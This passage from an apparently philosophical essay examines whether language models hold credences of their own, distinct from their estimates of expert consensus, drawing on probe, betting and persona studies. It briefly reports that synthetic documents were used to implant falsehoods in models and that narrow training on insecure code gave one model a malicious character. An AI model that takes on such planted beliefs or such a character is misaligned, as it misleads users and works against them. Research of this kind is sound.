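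Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether the classifier's output shows a model's real view and the written answer distorts it. In the two older models they studied, neither was a complete record of what the model had learned, because each had information that the other lacked. The classifiers were usually more accurate than the models' own answers, but most disagreements arose when the classifier or the model was unsure. Combining the two was more accurate than using the classifier alone in four of six comparisons. In one of these, on science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1 percent of the time, the classifier 88.6 percent and the combination 90.5 percent.

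### "True" and "generally accepted"

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a further objection that adding negations to the training set doesn't answer. Somebody has to label the training statements, and people can label a statement reliably only if it is uncontroversial. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 such statements:

| | Generally accepted | Generally rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True | 500 | 0 |
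| False | 0 | 500 |

A classifier that found the network's record of what is true would get all 1,000 right, and so would one that found its record of what people accept. The training set gives no reason to prefer either classifier. Their outputs would differ only on statements that belong in the empty cells, and a disputed claim may well be one of those statements.

Popular misconceptions help to separate truth from popular belief, because many people believe them and they are false. But experimenters label them false because experts reject them, so these statements can't separate truth from expert acceptance. If the experts are mistaken about some of them, the labels will be wrong too, and a classifier that detects expert acceptance will score higher than one that detects truth.

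*Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its classifiers probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues are consistent with this. They used synthetic documents to implant falsehoods in models, and standard classifiers labeled most of those falsehoods as true.

Claims that people once believed but that are now known to be false offer a partial way to distinguish truth from consensus. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined such claims. The pattern of activity that distinguished them from claims that people of the era also considered false was almost unrelated to the pattern for truth. The network therefore seems to represent "people believed this then" separately from "this is true". But modern texts describe those old beliefs as mistakes, so the finding doesn't show that a network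 separates truth from what people accept now. A stricter test could use a model trained only on text from before 1931. Experimenters could train a classifier on statements that were uncontroversial in 1930 and apply it to continental drift.

Even if a classifier had found truth, its output might not be the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the classifier to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Similarly, training rewards the classifier for accuracy, whether or not the model uses the information the classifier has found. To count as the model's credence, the classifier's output should at least help predict what the model does.

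### Stated probabilities and bets

Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because the software picks each token partly by chance. A model that writes "30 percent" might have written "40 percent" on another run. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces this problem by asking for a probability five times, without mentioning any decision that depends on it, and averaging the answers. If single answers typically vary by 10 percentage points, an average of five varies by about 4.5.

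Averaging doesn't help if the figure is a stock reply, or if post-training has pushed all the answers in the same direction. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs can produce a reply that fits its training without consulting any internal record of those beliefs. Researchers therefore need to check the figure against something else, most obviously the model's decisions.

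Consider a bet that pays 2 points if an event happens and costs 1 point if it doesn't. A model that states a probability of 60 percent should expect to gain

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points

by accepting and nothing by refusing. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is one-third here. If the model refuses, it looks as though its credence is below one-third, whatever it said.

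Several bets can narrow the credence to a range. A model that gives a laboratory accident a 30 percent chance should accept a bet on it that wins 4 points or loses 1, which is worth 0.5 points on average. It should refuse a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, which is worth −0.1. Those two choices would place its credence between 20 and 33 percent.

A model may also refuse a bet because it is cautious about risk or has learned to discourage gambling. The points are imaginary, and a bet on the origin of a virus may never pay out because nobody may ever settle the question. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model's stated probability is insincere.

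### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read a transcript of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the social-science cases, it read a description of an experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

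Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for a likelihood, as a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 came in matched sets. For example, a model might have to screen anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of disease, decide whether to take a bet that gained 4 points or lost 1, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. All three versions call for the same decision.

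Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They treated stated probabilities as scattered around *z*. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula was

log[*P*(yes)/*P*(no)] = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

with *β*ⱼ above zero, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Together, *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ determine the value of *z* at which the model is evenly split, and *β*ⱼ determines how sharply it switches there.

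Suppose that for the 2-to-1 bet, e^*α* is 4 and *β* is 2. The odds of accepting are then 4 × [*z*/(1 − *z*)]². At *z* = 1/3, where the bet breaks even, the odds are 1 to 1. At *z* = 0.6 they are 4 × 1.5² = 9, so the model accepts 90 percent of the time and refuses 10 percent. So a model that states 60 percent and refuses the bet once may still have a coherent credence. If it refused most of the time, its choices would conflict with the stated figure.

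Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula's constants from one group of cases and tested it on others. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the answers. For capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers (R²). Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

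Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow *z*, but the link was noisy and depended on the wording. They often needed a higher *z* to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision described in other terms. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, which also came closest to the thresholds in their instructions. For those models, the fitted formula accurately predicted decisions on a subject, or of a type, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it.

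Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a check that uses the facts of each case. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent chance of disease but screens only 50 of them, and 16 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 4 of the other 50. If the stated probability had captured everything relevant, the two groups would have had similar rates of illness, so the model's decisions must have used information that the probability left out. When Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this check on *z*, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5 percent of the outcome's overall rate.

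They also measured how much a model's credence depends on the particular reasoning it writes. For 30 cases in each subject, two models wrote five passages of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the passages. The evidence was the same every time, so these differences came from chance variation in the reasoning. A credence measured after one chain of thought depends partly on that chain, so an experimenter who wants to describe the model as a whole should average over several.

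### When the measures disagree

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found much less unity in small open models. After a model answered a factual question, Tran repeated the question, agreed with the answer, called it wrong or supplied a different one. Tran took four confidence readings from the same conversations.

In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was steady or rising. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns. The probability the model assigned to its own answer being true hardly changed unless the user pushed for a plausible wrong answer. When the model switched from a right answer to that wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average.

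Tran also fitted a classifier to the model's activations on its first answers and then left the classifier unchanged. The classifier's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong twice in a row. The score seemed to track whether the model kept its answer, not whether the answer was true. This finding held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in Llama-3-8B, and failed in four other models.

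The two studies are compatible. Smolin and Wilder compared different written answers, including those of much stronger models, with no user pushing back. Tran compared written answers with internal readings, in small models and often under pressure. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were less coherent.

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim has therefore held up well for token probabilities and for small models. It now looks too pessimistic for the stated probabilities of strong models, if a credence is just a number that predicts what the model says and chooses. But Keeling and Street used a stricter definition, in which a credence is a mental state that causes behaviour as human confidence does. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

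### Adding expert opinion to the test

Coherence doesn't show where a credence came from. In the earlier example of 100 documents, the echo at 0.90 and the weigher at 0.43 would both fit Smolin and Wilder's formula perfectly if each stated its figure and bet accordingly. Training a model for coherence, as *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* proposes, could make its choices match its stated beliefs without changing where those beliefs came from.

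Smolin and Wilder's cases make pure copying less likely, because the training text probably contained no opinions about those patients. But a model could still apply what doctors usually say about age and blood pressure, and a Werewolf transcript includes what the other players say about one another. None of the 16 prompts was about expert opinion, so a separate estimate of consensus had little chance to appear as the second hidden number.

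An experimenter could add that estimate. In separate conversations, the model would say what probability most kidney specialists would give for each patient. If *m* is its answer, the formula for a decision becomes

log[*P*(yes)/*P*(no)] = *α* + *β* × log[*z*/(1 − *z*)] + *γ* × log[*m*/(1 − *m*)].

Here *z* would have to come only from the likelihood answers, because a *z* inferred from the decisions would necessarily predict them. If *z* and *m* matched in every case, the model would show no sign of a credence apart from its estimate of consensus. If they differed and *β* stayed well above zero, *z* would be influencing decisions in a way that *m* couldn't explain. If only *γ* stayed well above zero, the model would be acting on what it thought experts believed, regardless of the likelihood it gave as its own.

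The outcomes would show whether the differences are informative. Suppose the model puts expert opinion at 30 percent for each of 200 patients, but its own credence is near 45 percent for half of them and near 15 percent for the rest. If 43 patients in the first group and 17 in the second have the disease, *z* contains information that *m* lacks. If 30 patients in each group have it, the model's departures from its estimate of expert opinion are noise.

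If *z* rested on three answers and *m* on one, averaging alone could make *z* the better predictor, so the model would need to estimate expert opinion in three matching ways. The model might also be wrong about what specialists think, in which case *z* could predict better than *m* merely by following the specialists' real opinion. Experimenters could rule that out by having specialists judge the same patients. For a claim such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, experimenters could survey specialists and compare the model's choices with *z* and *m*, but they would have no outcome to check them against.

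## Whether reporting consensus and reporting one's own credence can come apart

An experimenter who asks a model for its own credence, and then for its estimate of what specialists think, assumes that these are two different things. Several philosophical arguments suggest that they aren't. According to some, a model has no credence, or there is no single entity to hold one. According to others, a model has a credence, but it could only be consensus in another form. Separating three reports that a model might give about the same claim helps show how much each argument would rule out.

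### Three reports about one claim

Suppose a model has access to the main studies of a disputed medical claim and a survey of specialists. It could report an estimate of expert opinion, such as "about 70 percent of specialists accept the claim". It could report its first-order credence (forum writers call this an independent impression), which is based on the studies alone and might be 60 percent. Or it could report its all-things-considered credence, which also counts the specialists' opinion as evidence.

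To get from 60 percent to an all-things-considered credence, the model has to decide how much the specialists' opinion is worth. Suppose it treats their consensus as a 4 to 1 witness, meaning that they would be four times as likely to reach this consensus if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds are then

0.60/0.40 × 4 = 1.5 × 4 = 6,

which is a credence of 6/7, or about 86 percent.

The answer is higher than both 60 and 70 because the studies and the specialists are two separate reasons to accept the claim, and together they support it more strongly than either does alone. The 70 percent doesn't enter the calculation because it is a share of people, not a probability. The model has to judge from the specialists' record how strongly a majority of that size supports the claim.

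Multiplying by 4 is correct only if the specialists relied on something the model hasn't already counted. Once the model has taken the studies into account, the right factor is

*P*(opinion | studies, claim true) / *P*(opinion | studies, claim false).

If the specialists based their opinion only on the same studies, then given those studies they would have reached the same opinion whether or not the claim was true. The factor is then 1, and the credence should stay at 60 percent. Raising it to 86 percent would count the studies twice, once directly and once through the specialists' opinion.

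| What the specialists relied on | Factor their opinion adds | All-things-considered credence |
|---|---|---|
| Only evidence the model hasn't seen | 4 | 0.86 |
| The same studies and some further evidence | 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 | 0.80 |
| Only the same studies | 1 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, the specialists' opinion would multiply the odds by 4 for someone who had seen none of the evidence. Studies that the model and the specialists have both seen account for a factor of 1.5, so the opinion should multiply the model's odds by only 4 / 1.5, or about 2.67.

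The last row assumes that the model judged the studies correctly. If the specialists read the same studies and concluded that they support 80 percent, somebody has misjudged them, and philosophers differ over how peers should respond to such a disagreement. In a 2007 paper, David Christensen imagined two friends who each calculate their share of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. He thinks each should become much less confident, because they have equally good records at this. Each should also judge the other's reliability without relying on the disputed sum, since otherwise either could dismiss the other just for getting a different answer. Adam Elga similarly held that the friends should give each other the weight they would have agreed on before they disagreed. Thomas Kelly had argued in 2005 that this kind of view overlooks who reasoned correctly. On his view, the friend who got the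 bill right still has good support for the answer, despite the other's mistake.

On Elga's view, the model's credence should depend on how often specialists have been right in disagreements like this one. If their record is much better than the model's, its credence should move most of the way from 60 to 80 percent. It still shouldn't rise to 86 percent, because the specialists' reading of the studies would replace the model's own reading rather than add to it.

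Christensen, Elga and Kelly disagree about what credence a person should have, all things considered, but they all assume that the person can say what they made of the evidence before hearing from anyone else. That assumption is in doubt for a language model.

### Whether there is a credence to report

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences report nothing. Their first premise is that words need a speaker's intentions to mean something. Suppose Sita sees a shape in a window, believes it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The shape is actually a piece of sports equipment. Most people would call her statement false, even if everyone around her had assumed she meant the equipment, so her intention seems to have helped determine what she said. They extend this to all words, because any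 string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker needs some intention to use one of those languages, though she may be unable to put that intention into words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models lack such intentions. A model works on numbered tokens, and the same kind of network could work on protein sequences or brain scans without being able to tell the difference. Since training rewards it only for predicting tokens, they conclude that any beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens. A belief that "yes" follows a certain question 30 percent of the time is not a 30 percent credence that a virus escaped from a laboratory, and is much closer to repeating the training data.

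However, this argument applies equally to all three reports. "About 70 percent of specialists accept it" has to refer to specialists, just as "I put it at 60 percent" has to refer to the claim. Someone who accepts the argument therefore can't conclude that a model reports consensus instead of its own view, because the model would be reporting neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that users can learn from a model's output by reading it as though a competent speaker had written it. On that reading, an experimenter can still run the independence test on the number that users take to be the model's credence.

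The premise about models is also weaker than the one about people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only at the input. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?* how each layer then updates the vector with information from earlier in the text. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays", it combines the two names into a representation of the basketball player and retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. In the same way, the vectors for "bat" after a passage about caves and after a passage about cricket will differ by the later layers. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't refer to bats, though it doesn't prove that it does.

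Levinstein and Herrmann answer the point about training with the example of an investor. She may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about how firms will perform. Likewise, a network rewarded only for predicting text may do better if it keeps track of what is true. They don't claim that this must happen, since evolutionary theorists have described conditions in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage.

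When a claim is disputed, predicting text about it may often depend more on what people believed than on what was true. To predict the next line of a 1960s article on stomach ulcers, a network needs information about what doctors believed at the time. Information about the real cause would help only with less common texts, such as a report of an experiment whose result surprised them. So although the investor example shows how a model could come to have beliefs about the world, it gives more reason to expect the model to represent opinion accurately than to have an accurate credence in the disputed claim itself.

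Other philosophers start from behaviour. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief is a good way to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that crediting models with beliefs and desires is appealing because people could then explain a model's behaviour in the way they already explain the behaviour of humans and animals.

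*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this idea to language agents, programs that add a written memory and a planning routine to a language model. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. An observer who didn't know the goal would struggle to explain these conversations. Interpretationists have to avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, so Dennett requires a belief attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

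By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single number predicts a strong model's answers and bets is good evidence that the model has a credence. But interpretationism doesn't guarantee that this credence is separate from consensus. If an observer could predict every choice from the model's estimate of expert opinion, the observer would have no reason to attribute a separate credence to the model.

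Representationalists think that successful prediction isn't enough for belief, which must be an internal state that plays a particular role. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Jacqueline Harding: the state must carry information about something, the system must use it, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The last condition helps to distinguish a model's own credence from a record of the consensus. When many writers accept a false claim, a state that represents how many accept it can still be accurate, but a state that represents the claim as true is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good support for internal representations in language models but leave open whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs would also require.

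One defence of the claim that language models' output has meaning is Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* still means what Carson wrote, although the machine intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves meaning because it reproduces the text faithfully, which a language model generally doesn't. Even if the comparison works, a photocopy of the words "I think this is likely" expresses what their author thought, not what the photocopier thinks. Meaning of this kind could let a model pass on what experts have said, but it couldn't make "I put it at 60 percent" a report of the model's own credence.

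### What a belief is supposed to do

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, give different answers for base models and assistants. They accept for the sake of argument that a network can represent the world, but they point out that not every representation is a belief. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not a mistake if you aren't one, but believing it is, because beliefs are supposed to be true.

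Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models don't generally have beliefs, because the function of their internal states is to help predict text. A network might build an accurate model of the world for that purpose, but an inaccurate one would be just as good if it predicted the text equally well. Post-training can change this if it rewards true answers, because accuracy then also becomes part of the internal states' function. Training on text that developers chose because it was true might have a similar effect.

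They concede that a human rater can reward only what the rater believes to be true. This is a serious limitation for disputed claims, because raters who follow the consensus would give the model's internal states the function of matching the consensus. A reward that depends on how an event turned out, or on whether a proof passes a mechanical check, avoids this problem.

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether a model's credences ought to be coherent. It isn't obvious why they should be when the training text contradicts itself. The requirement is clearer for people, who are trying to describe a world that contains no contradictions. If a model aims at truth, the philosopher James Joyce's accuracy argument for coherence applies to it too.

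Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its denial. Exactly one of the two is true, so the squared errors add up to

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52,

whichever it is. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The model could therefore be sure of reducing its error by changing its credences, without learning anything about the claim.

This requirement applies to a model's own credences, whether first-order or all-things-considered, but not to the opinions it describes. If 60 percent of specialists agree with a statement in one survey and 60 percent agree with its denial in another, a model can report both figures without making a mistake. Giving both figures as its own credences would be a mistake, and the match with the surveys would suggest that the model had copied them. Incoherence without such a match is harder to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues note that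 a model's contradictory beliefs may be a failure of rationality or the result of learning successfully from contradictory text.

### Who would hold the credence

A credence must also belong to something, and Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates. One is the model, meaning the architecture and trained weights. The weights are the same in every conversation, but they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that it is hard to attribute one set of beliefs to them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reached a similar conclusion in 2025, arguing from interpretationism.

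The idea that the credence belongs to the hardware running the model fits poorly with how conversations work. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each processor also handles messages from many other users. If the hardware held the credence, a user could talk to several believers in one conversation without noticing.

Many philosophers prefer to identify the believer with a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. This view has a problem when a company switches models partway through a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a reasoning model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore identifies the believer with the thread of the conversation, which can continue from one model to another. He says the thread has "quasi-beliefs", a term meant to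 leave open whether they are beliefs in the full sense.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. On his view, the only links between one step of the computation and the next are the transcript and the shared weights, which are too thin to connect the steps into one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more information passes between steps. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and consults them later. In Llama 3 70B, the processing of token 101 can draw on

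8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate channels, one for each combination of 8 attention heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier tokens, and each channel carries 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the same weights would produce the same stored results again from the same transcript, so it is debatable whether this adds a new kind of continuity. It does show that the model carries forward its processing of the earlier text as well as the words.

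Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a persona helps identify the believer, within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can also give it a malicious character that appears in unrelated contexts.

Giving a model a different character seems to change some of its beliefs more than others. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. These identities barely changed the models' answers about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They had more effect on a 42-question survey about topics such as morality, authority and human nature, with the largest changes in the tax-evasion role.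 An answer that a model gives in every role is more likely to be its own belief than one it gives in a single role, though the model could still be repeating its training data in all of them.

The choice of holder affects what an experiment measures, since different things can change each candidate's credence:

| Possible holder | What could change its credence |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Further training |
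| One conversation | Evidence or opinions in the prompt |
| A persona | Post-training, or an instruction to play someone else |

Slocum and colleagues changed a model's weights by training it on invented documents, whereas experiments that put studies or surveys in the prompt affect only one conversation. The same model could be shown different studies in two conversations and reach credences of 0.3 and 0.7 without being mistaken in either, just as two people could after reading different books.

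Uncertainty about who holds a credence is a problem for the first-order and all-things-considered credences, which are supposed to be somebody's own, but not for an estimate of expert opinion, which can be right or wrong whoever gives it. An experimenter can still compare the reports without settling who the believer is, by asking for all of them with the same model, persona and preceding text. A change of holder then can't explain a difference between the answers. This control matters because some models in Chen and colleagues' persuasion study reversed many of their verdicts when given a different role.

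### Whether everything learned from text is consensus

A model's credence can differ greatly from the consensus even if the model learned everything it knows from what people wrote, so it need not be consensus in processed form. In the earlier example of 100 documents, an echo reached 0.90 and a careful weigher reached 0.43 from the same text. Text also contains data, and a table of patients' outcomes is evidence even if its author drew the wrong conclusion from it.

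People depend heavily on one another's word too. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to trust colleagues about parts of the work they couldn't check. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else has it.

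A historian of ancient Rome, like a language model, has learned almost everything she knows about the subject from texts. She can still notice that three chroniclers copied a fourth, and give more weight to a letter written at the time. She can have her own credence about why Caesar invaded Gaul, so learning from text doesn't rule out having one.

The comparison is weaker for perception. A child who hears that the stove is hot can touch it, and over the years such checks show which people tend to be right about what. During pretraining, a model can only compare text with other text, so a common enough mistake can make the sources that repeat it look reliable. This difference matters less for technical claims, because few people with an opinion about stomach bacteria have looked at them through a microscope.

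People can also produce evidence that nobody has yet written about. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium he suspected of causing ulcers, and his stomach became inflamed. A model without tools can calculate and draw inferences, but it can't run a physical experiment like Marshall's.

How much a tool narrows this gap depends on what it connects the model to. A model that runs a simulation or reads a laboratory instrument gets a result that no one had asserted, while a search engine mostly returns more of what people have said. Hofweber and colleagues similarly say that training a model on comic books doesn't give it perception, but that a camera pointed at the world might.

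In 2024 Hofweber and colleagues argued that the Bayesian rule for revising beliefs didn't yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. Their argument is more plausible for a model that answers from its weights than for a system that chooses a test, runs it and reads the result. They also say that people get evidence by learning directly from others in communication. A user who pastes a new study into a prompt gives the model information in a very similar way.

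Experiments with small models suggest that a network can revise its beliefs reasonably without any senses. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson used the same very simple artificial language as in their work with simulated authors. When they introduced a new fact, the models adjusted their other beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, provided that the models kept training on text they had generated. The new facts were plain sentences in that language, so the result doesn't show that a model can judge when to distrust a report.

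The argument from text fails as a general rule, but for particular claims it can be right that a model's first-order credence is only another version of its estimate of opinion. Suppose 40 travel guides repeat that a certain inn once sheltered a king, and none of them gives a source. Apart from general knowledge about inns and kings, a model has only the repetition to go on. Its first-order credence should then stay close to the rate at which such legends turn out to be true, and an accurate answer would mention that the only support is what people say.

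### Whether a model can set consensus aside

A model might have evidence about a claim and still be unable to report what that evidence alone supports. The opinions in its training text shaped the weights it uses to judge the evidence, and it can't remove their influence when someone asks for an independent impression.

People can't remove their education either. When forum writers ask for an independent impression, they are asking people not to treat others' belief in a claim as a reason to believe it, but people can still use what teachers and colleagues have taught them. A doctor can set aside other people's belief in a claim and still rely on medical training to decide whether a trial was well designed. A model should be able to do the same if consensus has shaped only its methods and background knowledge. The problem arises when consensus has also shaped its answer to the question itself.

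Return to the medical claim, where the studies alone supported odds of 1.5 and the consensus was worth a factor of 4. Suppose that training has already built half the weight of the consensus into the model's judgment, measured in log-odds. This multiplies the odds by √4, or 2, so the model reports 75 percent as its first-order credence instead of 60. If it then adds the specialists' opinion in full, the odds become

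1.5 × 2 × 4 = 12,

and the all-things-considered credence rises to 92 percent instead of 86. The model has counted part of the consensus twice, and nothing in the calculation would alert it to the mistake.

This argument therefore most directly threatens the first-order credence and any all-things-considered credence built on it. It is less of a problem for a model that gives only an all-things-considered credence, because that credence should take other people's opinions into account, and the only question is how much weight they get. The argument does not undermine an estimate of expert opinion, except that the model may confuse what experts think with what its training text most often asserts.

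An experimenter could try to measure the influence by giving the model the same studies with an invented name in place of the drug's real one. If the model gave the claim a probability of 60 percent with the invented name and 75 percent with the real one, the real name would have doubled the odds. Some of that increase might be legitimate, because the real name also lets the model draw on information it learned about the drug's chemistry. The experimenter could allow for this by including those facts in both versions.

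A model could also reduce the influence of consensus by judging each study separately, stating a likelihood ratio for it, and then combining the ratios. People who disagree about whether a drug works can often agree on whether a trial had a control group, so consensus about the drug is less likely to affect that judgment. In the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the steps were valid whatever most mathematicians believed about the conclusion. Medical evidence leaves more room for interpretation, and a model that already expects a certain answer could choose ratios that lead to it. Having it rate each disguised study in a new conversation would make this harder.

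Even a model that ignored every opinion could judge only the evidence that reached it, and consensus affects that too. Suppose researchers carry out ten equally good trials. Five of them double the odds of the claim and five halve them, so together they leave the odds where they started. If journals publish all five that support the accepted view but only one of the others, a model that starts at even odds and weighs each published trial correctly will reach

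2⁵ × 1/2 = 16,

a credence of 94 percent, when the full set of trials supports 50. A human reader of the same journals would make the same mistake. Either could correct for it by learning how often trials with unwelcome results go unpublished, provided that somebody has studied this and written it down.
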